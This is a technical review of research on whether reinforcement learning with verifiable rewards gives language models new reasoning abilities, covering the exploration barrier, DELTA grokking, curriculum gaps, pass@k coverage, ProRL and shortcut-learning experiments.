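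A model has to find a solution by chance before training can reinforce it, which researchers call the exploration barrier. Qu and colleagues tried to overcome this barrier by making the model's choice of tokens more random on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually produced successes on about 6% of these problems, and the extra randomness did no better. The randomness also tended to grow uncontrollably, until the model was exploring more or less at random.

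In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this barrier with a puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star with ten branches, each ten points long, and must give the path from the centre to a particular tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the puzzle. Standard reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero, and so did three more elaborate methods proposed for problems with few rewards.

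Two of those methods give credit for individual steps. They judge a step by completing the solution from there several times and counting the successes, but those completions also failed, so the steps earned no credit. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model to make the completions, the steps did earn credit, but the model being trained began repeating characters and still solved no problems.

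When half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones too, with no change to the training algorithm. Other easier puzzles didn't help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. In both cases, it kept failing the large puzzles. Training on a mixture of all four kinds also worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty when it isn't clear which will help.

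### DELTA: a long wait and a rapid climb

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of the whole sequence in a language model. Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. Several families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories, so that no solution in that form could have appeared in a model's pretraining data.

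In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours. It failed in all 128 attempts at each problem. It was then trained with GRPO on 742 such problems, and only programs that passed every test earned a reward. This training did not improve the model.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. The model could learn from this reward immediately, but its improvement levelled off after about 100 steps. When they kept using this reward, fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. They therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up before returning to the strict reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the 100 test problems.

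Each training step included 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is less than one success per step on average, so the equations above predict a long wait followed by a rapid climb. The success rate may therefore have been rising throughout the wait but been too low to see on an ordinary graph.

The researchers call the rise "grokking." The word originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to do well on new ones. In DELTA, success jumps on the training problems themselves, so the cause may be different.

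Similar curves appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, and with other problems. But all the runs used the same random seed, so they do not show how much the timing depends on chance. One run, on problems in which the tape has to match a more general pattern, collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered them.

#### What made it work

Besides the warm-up, another way to get the model started was to train it first on simpler Manufactoria families, but the choice of family mattered a great deal. After some basic problems, Sun and colleagues gave the model one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. One required it to match patterns of colours, and the other to read the colours as binary numbers and compare them. The model went on to master the original task almost completely after the pattern problems, but not after the number problems.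 The original task involves finding a sequence of colours, which is a kind of pattern matching, so the pattern problems probably taught the model a method it could reuse.

Two additions made the jump happen earlier. The first put up to three of the model's earlier successes on a problem back into the group whenever that problem came up again. The second showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue. However, reusing old successes slowed the final improvement, and adding the feedback made training less stable.

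The warm-up does not always work either. On a harder family of problems, in which the program must add colours to the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model succeed where it had failed in 128 attempts, and that the change can be abrupt. They also show that the outcome can depend heavily on the setup, since the same task would have seemed beyond the model's reach with the strict reward alone. The researchers clearly targeted this ability, because they chose both the problems and the partial credit to produce it.

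#### What transferred

To see how far such gains carry over, Sun and colleagues used a different set of problems, in which the model writes a program to predict where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be. They trained the model on the simplest level of six families of these problems, which involve features such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. Performance on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%.

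| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same families, same level | 70–85% |
| Same families, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same families, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same families, three levels harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a different approach | Near zero |

The result on new combinations is the most impressive, because the model had solved hardly any of them before training. The researchers suggest that programs are easy to combine, since a model can join the code for a moving container to the code for gravity. Training made almost no difference on the special cases, which included balls whose paths repeat perfectly.

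The bouncing problems provide weaker evidence about new abilities than the Manufactoria experiment because the starting model could already solve some of the simplest ones, which is why the researchers skipped the warm-up. The results show how far an improved skill transfers, but the model may have had that skill from the start.

### Gaps in difficulty

Easier problems helped in some of these experiments and not in others. A theory by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, explains part of the difference. They conclude that training proceeds steadily if the problems cover a smooth range of difficulty. If the range has large gaps, progress stops at each one and later resumes with a jump.

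The theory concerns a task in which the model starts from a given state and applies a list of operations in order. Longer lists make the problem harder. The reward depends only on the final state, but a single mistake almost always makes that state wrong, so a right answer is good evidence that the model followed the right steps.

Huang and colleagues assume a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. It only has to learn which operation comes next, and its attention starts out spread evenly over the list. Training uses plain policy gradient with the exact average gradient, so there is no sampling noise. The proofs hold in the limit of a very large number of possible states.

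When all the training lists have the same length, the model learns if they are short but gets stuck if they are long, because the training signal shrinks exponentially with length. Supervised learning that shows the model every intermediate state avoids this problem. When the training set mixes lengths, the short lists make the model better at individual steps, which eventually lets it learn longer lists.

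The reason that gaps matter is a version of the 20-step calculation in the previous section. For a list of L steps, success is roughly q^L, where q is approximately the accuracy on each step, and the training signal is proportional to q^L × (1 − q). The signal is therefore tiny when the model nearly always fails, and it fades again once the model has almost nothing left to learn. Suppose, for simplicity, that q is the same for lists of every length, and that the easiest problems have 10 steps:

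| Length of the next problems | Step accuracy at which their success reaches 1% | Success on 10-step problems by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 79% | 10% |
| 100 steps | 95.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 steps | 99.5% | 95% |

If the next problems have 20 steps, the model begins to solve them while it is still learning a lot from the 10-step ones. If they have 1,000 steps, it already solves nearly all the 10-step problems by the time it can solve any of the long ones. The last improvements in step accuracy come very slowly because the 10-step problems provide so little signal, and during this time success on the long problems looks like zero.

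Huang and colleagues prove that after a model masters one length, it reaches 1% success on the next far sooner when each length is only a fixed multiple of the last than when the multiple is very large. Their upper limit on the time it takes to climb from 1% to 99% is the same in both cases. A smooth range of difficulty makes overall progress steadier because the next climb starts sooner, but under the theory, success at each length may still rise abruptly.

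#### How well the experiments support the theory

A small network similar to the one in the proofs behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When it trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 steps, it learned each length without a long delay after the previous one. When it trained on lists of 5 and 35 steps, it learned the short lists but stayed near zero on the long ones until the experiment ended. The experiment therefore showed the predicted plateau but not the jump that the theory predicts will follow.

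*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a revised version published in June 2026, added experiments in which Qwen models multiplied whole numbers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 training steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. A model with 4 billion parameters learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers alone, so whether a task is too hard to start on depends on the model.

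They then trained the smaller model on either every length from three to nine digits or only three, six and nine digits. They trained the larger model on either four, six and ten digits or four, ten and eighteen. With smaller gaps between lengths, performance on each length began to improve soon after the previous one. With larger gaps, performance improved on the middle length only after a long delay and stayed at zero on the longest.

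These results are encouraging for the theory because they come from real language models trained with GRPO. However, the mixtures differ in more than their gaps. The smaller model's mixture with gaps has fewer problem lengths, and the larger model's includes much harder problems. The proofs also don't establish how large a gap is too large in practice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they vary only problem length, while hard problems in real training may need rare skills or involve planning and search.

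### Would a broad mixture of problems prevent jumps?

Whether an ability appears abruptly depends partly on which training problems the developer chose, not just on the task or the amount of RL compute. The same model can learn long multiplication gradually or get stuck for most of a run, depending on which number lengths are in the training set. A developer may be able to prevent an abrupt rise by adding intermediate problems or giving partial credit.

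Large laboratories train on many kinds of problems, which should make average scores smoother. Suppose a run of 10,000 steps covers 1,000 skills, and each skill goes from nothing to mastery in 50 steps, at a random time. The average score rises by about one percentage point every 100 steps, even though each skill appears abruptly. A smooth curve for the whole run is therefore weak evidence about any particular ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw.

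The individual skills would also grow smoothly only if the mixture included intermediate problems that teach the right methods, and a broad mixture may not include them. In DELTA, the binary-number problems were about as hard as the pattern problems, but training on them first did not help. Sun and colleagues conclude that adding loosely related problems does not reliably help.

Training on easy problems can even hinder learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, plus 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. At first, the share of hard problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose faster than when it trained on the hard problems alone, but it soon levelled off at a lower value. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, learning on the hard problem was considerably slower when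 the easy one was unrelated to it, and much less affected when the two were closely related.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. When two tasks compete for the same parameters, the one that already earns rewards produces larger updates, which can slow or reverse progress on the other. In Schaul and colleagues' simulations with eight competing tasks, the agent tended to learn the later tasks one at a time, with a longer plateau before each. By this account, training on a mixture of problems can create plateaus as well as remove them.

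Mixing every difficulty did solve the problem for the star puzzles, but those puzzles all required the same kind of search, and one of the easier versions taught it. The mathematics problems had much less in common, and there was a large gap in difficulty between the easy ones and the hard ones. A laboratory's full training set is probably more like the mathematics problems in both respects, although it likely has more levels of difficulty in between.

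Each problem also comes up less often in a large collection. Suppose that a run uses 500 problems per step from a pool of 100,000, with 16 attempts at each. Any one problem comes up about every 200 steps. If the model solves it 0.1% of the time and training on the other problems doesn't help, the first success will take about 12,600 steps on average, which is longer than R1-Zero's entire training run. If the developer filters out problems that the model never solves, as many do, the model won't train on that problem until training on others has made it able to solve it at least occasionally.

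Developers can fill such gaps deliberately. Qu and colleagues, for example, gave the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and had it finish the solution. After training on problems both with and without these hints, the model could solve more of the hard ones unaided. Leading laboratories may well use similar methods, but outsiders cannot check.

Broad training therefore probably makes overall performance improve smoothly, while some individual abilities still improve abruptly, especially where the training set has few related problems of intermediate difficulty. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model never solves at first. A jump from zero to near-perfect accuracy on these problems could go unnoticed in an average over thousands of easier ones.

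## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

The DELTA experiment used a task its researchers had invented, but most reasoning models learn from ordinary mathematics and programming problems, which resemble text their base models have already seen. To test whether this training adds new abilities, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning and compare how many problems it solves at least once. In mathematics, base models given enough attempts usually solve at least as many problems as trained models. In a few other tasks, trained models solve problems that their starting models failed in a thousand or more attempts.

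### Giving base models more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly available reasoning models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both of which other researchers had trained with zero RL. The models made 128 attempts at each problem in most of the larger tests and 1,024 in the smaller ones, such as the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems.

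The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

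The same thing happened with programming and with mathematics problems that include images. In one group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
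|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but its coverage fell by about five percentage points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave coverage between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

Yue and colleagues then measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own most typical solutions, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

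This test can detect new abilities, so a negative result after reinforcement learning is evidence against them. A Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitating a stronger model can therefore expand the range of problems a model solves, even where reinforcement learning does not.

The paper was runner-up for a best paper award at NeurIPS. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which they described as close to the frontier in reasoning, and found the same pattern. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously, writing that RLVR in the open-source community "may not yet" have matched AlphaGo, which discovered original strategies in Go.

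### Does this mean that training only elicits?

It is tempting to infer that reinforcement learning adds nothing new:

1. With enough attempts, the base model finds the right answer to almost every problem that the trained model solves.
2. A model that finds the right answer can do the reasoning the problem requires.
3. Therefore, reinforcement learning only makes the model use that reasoning more often.

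Whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, any base model would eventually write any solution, so the claim that a solution was "already in the base model" means little without a limit on attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

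Chance affects which problems a model solves within any limit on attempts. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem on 0.1% of attempts. If both get 1,024 attempts, there is a 46% chance that one solves it and the other doesn't. A list of problems that only one model solved will therefore include some that both models are equally able to solve.

A right answer may also be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a test of school mathematics, the base model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had done so for five of seven, with one more unclear. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely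 to pass every test. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' coverage, but not most of it.

Even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the practical gain can be large. One small model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles on the first attempt before reinforcement learning and 96% afterwards. With 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, it solved all of them both before and after training. The training elicited an existing ability, but this still helps most users because they can't check 2,048 answers. Someone with an automatic checker could use the base model instead, but would need much more computation.

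### Counting only correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers matter more than Yue's checks suggest. One of their examples is an AIME problem about colouring the corners of an octagon red or blue. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, split the problem into five cases and counted three wrongly, as 20, 40 and 46 instead of 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. The model may have remembered the answer, since the problem could have been in its pretraining data.

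Wen and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both correct reasoning and the right answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to that base model, on five mathematics tests with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters checked each one three times.

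The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on the stricter measure at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's pretraining data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, MATH500 and AMC 2023. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions and answers in forms that the trained model had not practised.

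The main weakness is the automatic checker. Wen and colleagues read some of its verdicts on difficult problems and found it fairly reliable, but it sometimes contradicted itself. They also told it to mark missing steps as errors, so it may fail a base model's short but valid solution and pass a trained model's solution that includes every step. In a later version of the paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR can extend what models can solve in both mathematics and programming.

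They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it is not. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are:

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Suppose 20% of a model's responses use correct reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while incorrect reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. Correct reasoning then receives an average training signal of about +1.46, and incorrect reasoning about −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The theory explains why training makes correct reasoning more common, but not how a model could acquire reasoning it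 never produced.

### Training for longer

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA raised a different objection in 2025, when they introduced a training method called ProRL. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and had stopped before the models could explore properly. ProRL trains on a wider range of tasks for much longer. It uses GRPO with several changes to keep the model's answers varied. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, and regularly updates that copy. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training produced new kinds of solutions, although coverage fell on some tasks.

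Wu's group, which includes several of ProRL's developers, later tested two versions of the model with far more attempts per problem. The group allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the others. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model had already been trained on R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

| Problems solved by | ProRL version 1 | ProRL version 2 |
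|---|---|---|
| Both starting and trained model | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Trained model only | 36 | 48 |
| Starting model only | 163 | 175 |
| Neither | 805 | 793 |

Version 2 solved 48 problems that the starting model did not, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Chance alone does not explain this difference, since it would produce about as many gains as losses. Some losses appeared only with many attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the model solved 4% with one attempt before training and 28% after, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 40% before training and 30% after.

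On three kinds of puzzle, however, version 1 kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. One was BoxNet, in which a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Reinforcement learning can therefore add some new abilities, at least within these limits on attempts, while reducing coverage overall.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why longer training might help. At first, updates mostly reinforce successful choices that the model already makes often, so better but rarer choices gain little and may become rarer. Once the common choices are nearly certain, updates to them shrink. If the model then happens to try a better choice, that choice can become more likely and the common ones less likely. Under this theory, coverage would fall early in training and might recover later.

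The published measurements do not clearly follow this order. In Yue's experiment, coverage on MATH500 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% by step 150, then fell to 95.4% by step 450. Wu and colleagues followed another model for 300 steps, and its coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose for a while but ended below where it started. These runs may have been too short to reach the later stage, but ProRL's runs were much longer. Its version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 and lost 12 more, so the net loss stayed at 127.

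More training steps also stop helping at some point. *BroRL* (2025) reports that version 2 had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the same training lowered its scores in mathematics and puzzles and raised its programming score only slightly. Training again from the 3,000-step point with more attempts per problem gave better scores in all three areas within 98 hours.

### Gains and losses in the same models

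Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. The researchers then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in six tests:

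| Test | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
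| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% | 39.0% → 38.6% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Coverage in mathematics fell in five of the six comparisons, although success on a single attempt rose in all six. But the individual changes are small. Qwen's loss on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its gain on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance could easily produce either change. Different research groups have repeatedly found a loss, which is stronger evidence for one than these individual results.

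The GPQA results are weak evidence about reasoning at 16 attempts per question. Each question has four options, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. A trained model can lose coverage simply because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The gains are clearest on BoxNet. Qwen solved 51 of the 100 puzzles after training, up from 34, and another version that also trained on 5,000 programming problems solved 67. The models had not trained on BoxNet, so the improvement was also untargeted. Gemma solved almost twice as many puzzles as before, but its success rate on a single attempt fell because it became less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve.

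On one puzzle, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749 after training. The puzzle required the model to deliver three boxes and move one of them to a neighbouring square first. The researchers compared one answer from each model. The original model's plan delivered only one box, while the trained model's plan completed the task. Both answers were in the required format, so better formatting does not explain the difference between them.

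In these results, coverage tends to grow where the starting model could solve few problems. Qwen already solved nearly all of MATH500 within 1,024 attempts, which left little to gain, but it still failed two-thirds of the BoxNet puzzles.

### Changing the mix of strategies

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, using 16 answers per question from each stage. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, described the main strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, and a second model checked the results. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming problem, the base model used three different methods, but all 16 of the trained model's answers used the same binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value.

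Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from all 16 base answers to the same question. In another programming problem, every base answer compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. The base model may already use these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. A second set of 16 base answers would probably also contain some strategies missing from the first.

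Cheng and colleagues explain the changes in coverage with a theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one problem also changes the choice of strategy on similar problems, including some on which the favoured strategy does not work. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 problems in a test of 100 require strategy A and 20 require strategy B, and that the model always succeeds if it chooses the right one:

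| | Uses A | Uses B | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before training | 30% | 1% | 24% | 100% |
| First model, after training | 90% | 0.001% | 72% | 80% |
| Second model, before training | 30% | 0.001% | 24% | 80% |
| Second model, after training | 60% | 1% | 48% | 100% |

Training makes both models much better on a single attempt, but it reduces the first model's coverage and increases the second's. Coverage changes because strategy B becomes too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts by the first model and common enough to appear in 1,024 attempts by the second, although neither model has learned a new strategy. More generally, Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage within N attempts depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts, so average success on a single attempt is a poor guide to coverage.

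A real case resembles the first model. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Before training, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts (37%), and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The drop from 37% is far too large to be chance.

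The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot rule out that training creates new ones. It does show that a rise in coverage alone is not proof of a new strategy.

### What repeated failure can rule out

A single valid solution from the base model shows that an ability is not new, provided the model worked it out rather than remembering it. Failure is harder to interpret because it only limits how high the model's success rate could be. If a model fails all k independent attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/k, or 0.29% for 1,024 attempts.

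Gemma's success rate on the BoxNet puzzle was therefore probably below 0.29% before training and about 73% afterwards, at least a 250-fold increase. By this report's definition, the ability is new within 1,024 attempts. But this test can hardly distinguish a starting rate of 0.1% from a starting rate of zero. If the rate was 0.1%, training could have reinforced the model's own rare successes on similar puzzles, whereas if it was zero, training must have built the solution from skills learned elsewhere.

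Testing many similar problems gives a more precise estimate of a model's success rate. If a model fails 1,024 attempts at each of 100 problems that require the same skill, its average success rate on them is probably below 0.003%. Ordinary mathematics tests do not allow this, because each problem requires a different mixture of skills and some may have appeared in the pretraining data. Invented tasks such as DELTA's avoid both difficulties, since researchers can generate many new problems that require the same skill. Outsiders also need access to the base model, which the developers of the most advanced models generally do not release.

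## Controlled experiments on whether training builds new methods

Counting a base model's successes shows which answers it can reach, but not whether a trained model reaches them by a new method. It is very hard to tell whether a method is new to an ordinary model, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining text. Some researchers have built artificial tasks and controlled what the model learned beforehand, while others have looked for changes inside the network. In the artificial tasks, reinforcement learning has produced methods that the model had never seen, but only when earlier training had supplied the necessary components. Inside ordinary models trained on mathematics, the clearest changes so far concern how the models lay out their answers.

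### Shortcuts in an invented language

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ran the most tightly controlled experiment. They invented a language of 20 letters in which each letter stands for one or more short strings, and no string belongs to two letters. In one version, q can stand for nd, s for iq, and a for qs. Replacing a string with its letter is a contraction, and the reverse is an expansion. To reduce ndiq to a single letter, a model can make three contractions:

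1. nd becomes q, which leaves qiq.
2. iq becomes s, which leaves qs.
3. qs becomes a.

The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions in which each step applied only one rule. If the model later combines two rules in one step, it cannot be recalling an example.

They then trained it with GRPO. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it ended on the right letter and had the required format, and 0 otherwise. The checker did not test whether the steps in between followed the rules, so attempts with illegal steps could also receive 1. But the researchers knew every rule, so they could classify every step afterwards.

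Answers were limited to 256 tokens. A solution that contracts one string at a time fits within this limit at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training covered only levels 1 to 3. Above level 1, the model has to save steps, which it can do legally by merging successive contractions (going from qiq straight to a) or by making separate contractions at once (going from ndiq straight to qs). Either shortcut solves the example in two steps instead of three.

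The test had 16 problems at each level. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at the two hardest levels. It failed all 32,768 attempts at those two levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts, which is strong evidence of a new ability.

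However, the length limit affects what counts as new. The base model failed above level 1 partly because the only method it had learned was too long to fit within the limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the hard problems one contraction at a time. Training gave it a shorter method for a kind of problem it could already sometimes solve.

The base model had already solved four problems above level 1, so it must have skipped at least one step in each of those attempts, whether or not the rules allowed it. Reinforcement learning therefore had rare, accidental shortcuts to build on. But the hardest problems required the model to save three or four steps in a single answer, which the base model never managed.

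#### How the shortcuts spread

Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions. Merged contractions started to become more common near iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones near iteration 12,500. Simultaneous contractions appeared later still. The model found new merged contractions fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing ones it had found earlier.

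Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a phase transition, but it took thousands of iterations, and success on the test problems also rose gradually. This report therefore counts the ability as new but not abrupt. However, their curves average three runs, so a particular shortcut may have spread faster within one run than the averages show.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model to imitate its own successful attempts and ignore the failures. This model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest short on the hardest problems. It tried many different shortcuts, but most were illegal.

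The reason is that a successful attempt can contain an illegal step, and imitation copies the whole attempt. GRPO also learns from failures. Whether it makes a step more or less likely depends roughly on

(share of successful attempts that contain the step) − (share of failed attempts that contain it)

Suppose two attempts in a group of four succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and both failures. The formula gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely, while imitation trains the model to repeat it. The formula omits parts of the real update, but it fits the counts, in which illegal steps stayed rare under GRPO. The counts are of individual steps, so they do not measure how many of the hardest problems the model solved without any illegal step.

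#### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how heavily the pretraining chains favored contractions. By default, they gave contractions four times the weight of expansions, so a string with three possible expansions and one possible contraction would contract 4/7 of the time instead of 1/4. The extra weight also made contractions more likely to follow one another. When contractions had little extra weight, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts.

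To find out which of the two effects mattered, the researchers built another set of chains with about as many contractions as one of the successful versions, but fewer of them in a row. A model pretrained on these chains developed few shortcuts. Its pretraining data contained the same rules about as often, but fewer examples of a reduction carried through several steps. Two base models with the same factual knowledge can therefore respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

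### The same test in a language model

In the invented language, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, had to simplify logical circuits. An XOR gate outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false is A, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. Removing the two gates one at a time takes two steps, while a shortcut removes both in one.

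The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples that removed one gate at a time, then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough to simplify one gate at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts each. This time a solution counted only if every step was valid, and every solution at the harder levels used at least one shortcut.

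| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied the first two shortcuts to variables it had not seen in those positions, so it had not memorised particular strings. It also found the third, which resembles them because the part in brackets always has the same value. It never used the fourth, which depends on a different idea.

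Qwen's pretraining text almost certainly included some Boolean algebra, and hiding the gates' names does not remove that knowledge, so the experiment with the invented language is better evidence that the shortcuts were new. The circuit experiment better supports the claim that an ordinary language model can learn shortcuts that apply more widely.

### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

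A shortcut merges steps that a model already knows. Researchers disagree about the related question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine separate skills. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can. Their models learned to apply one text-changing function to the output of another. For example, a model that can reverse a word and can double its letters would learn to do one and then the other.

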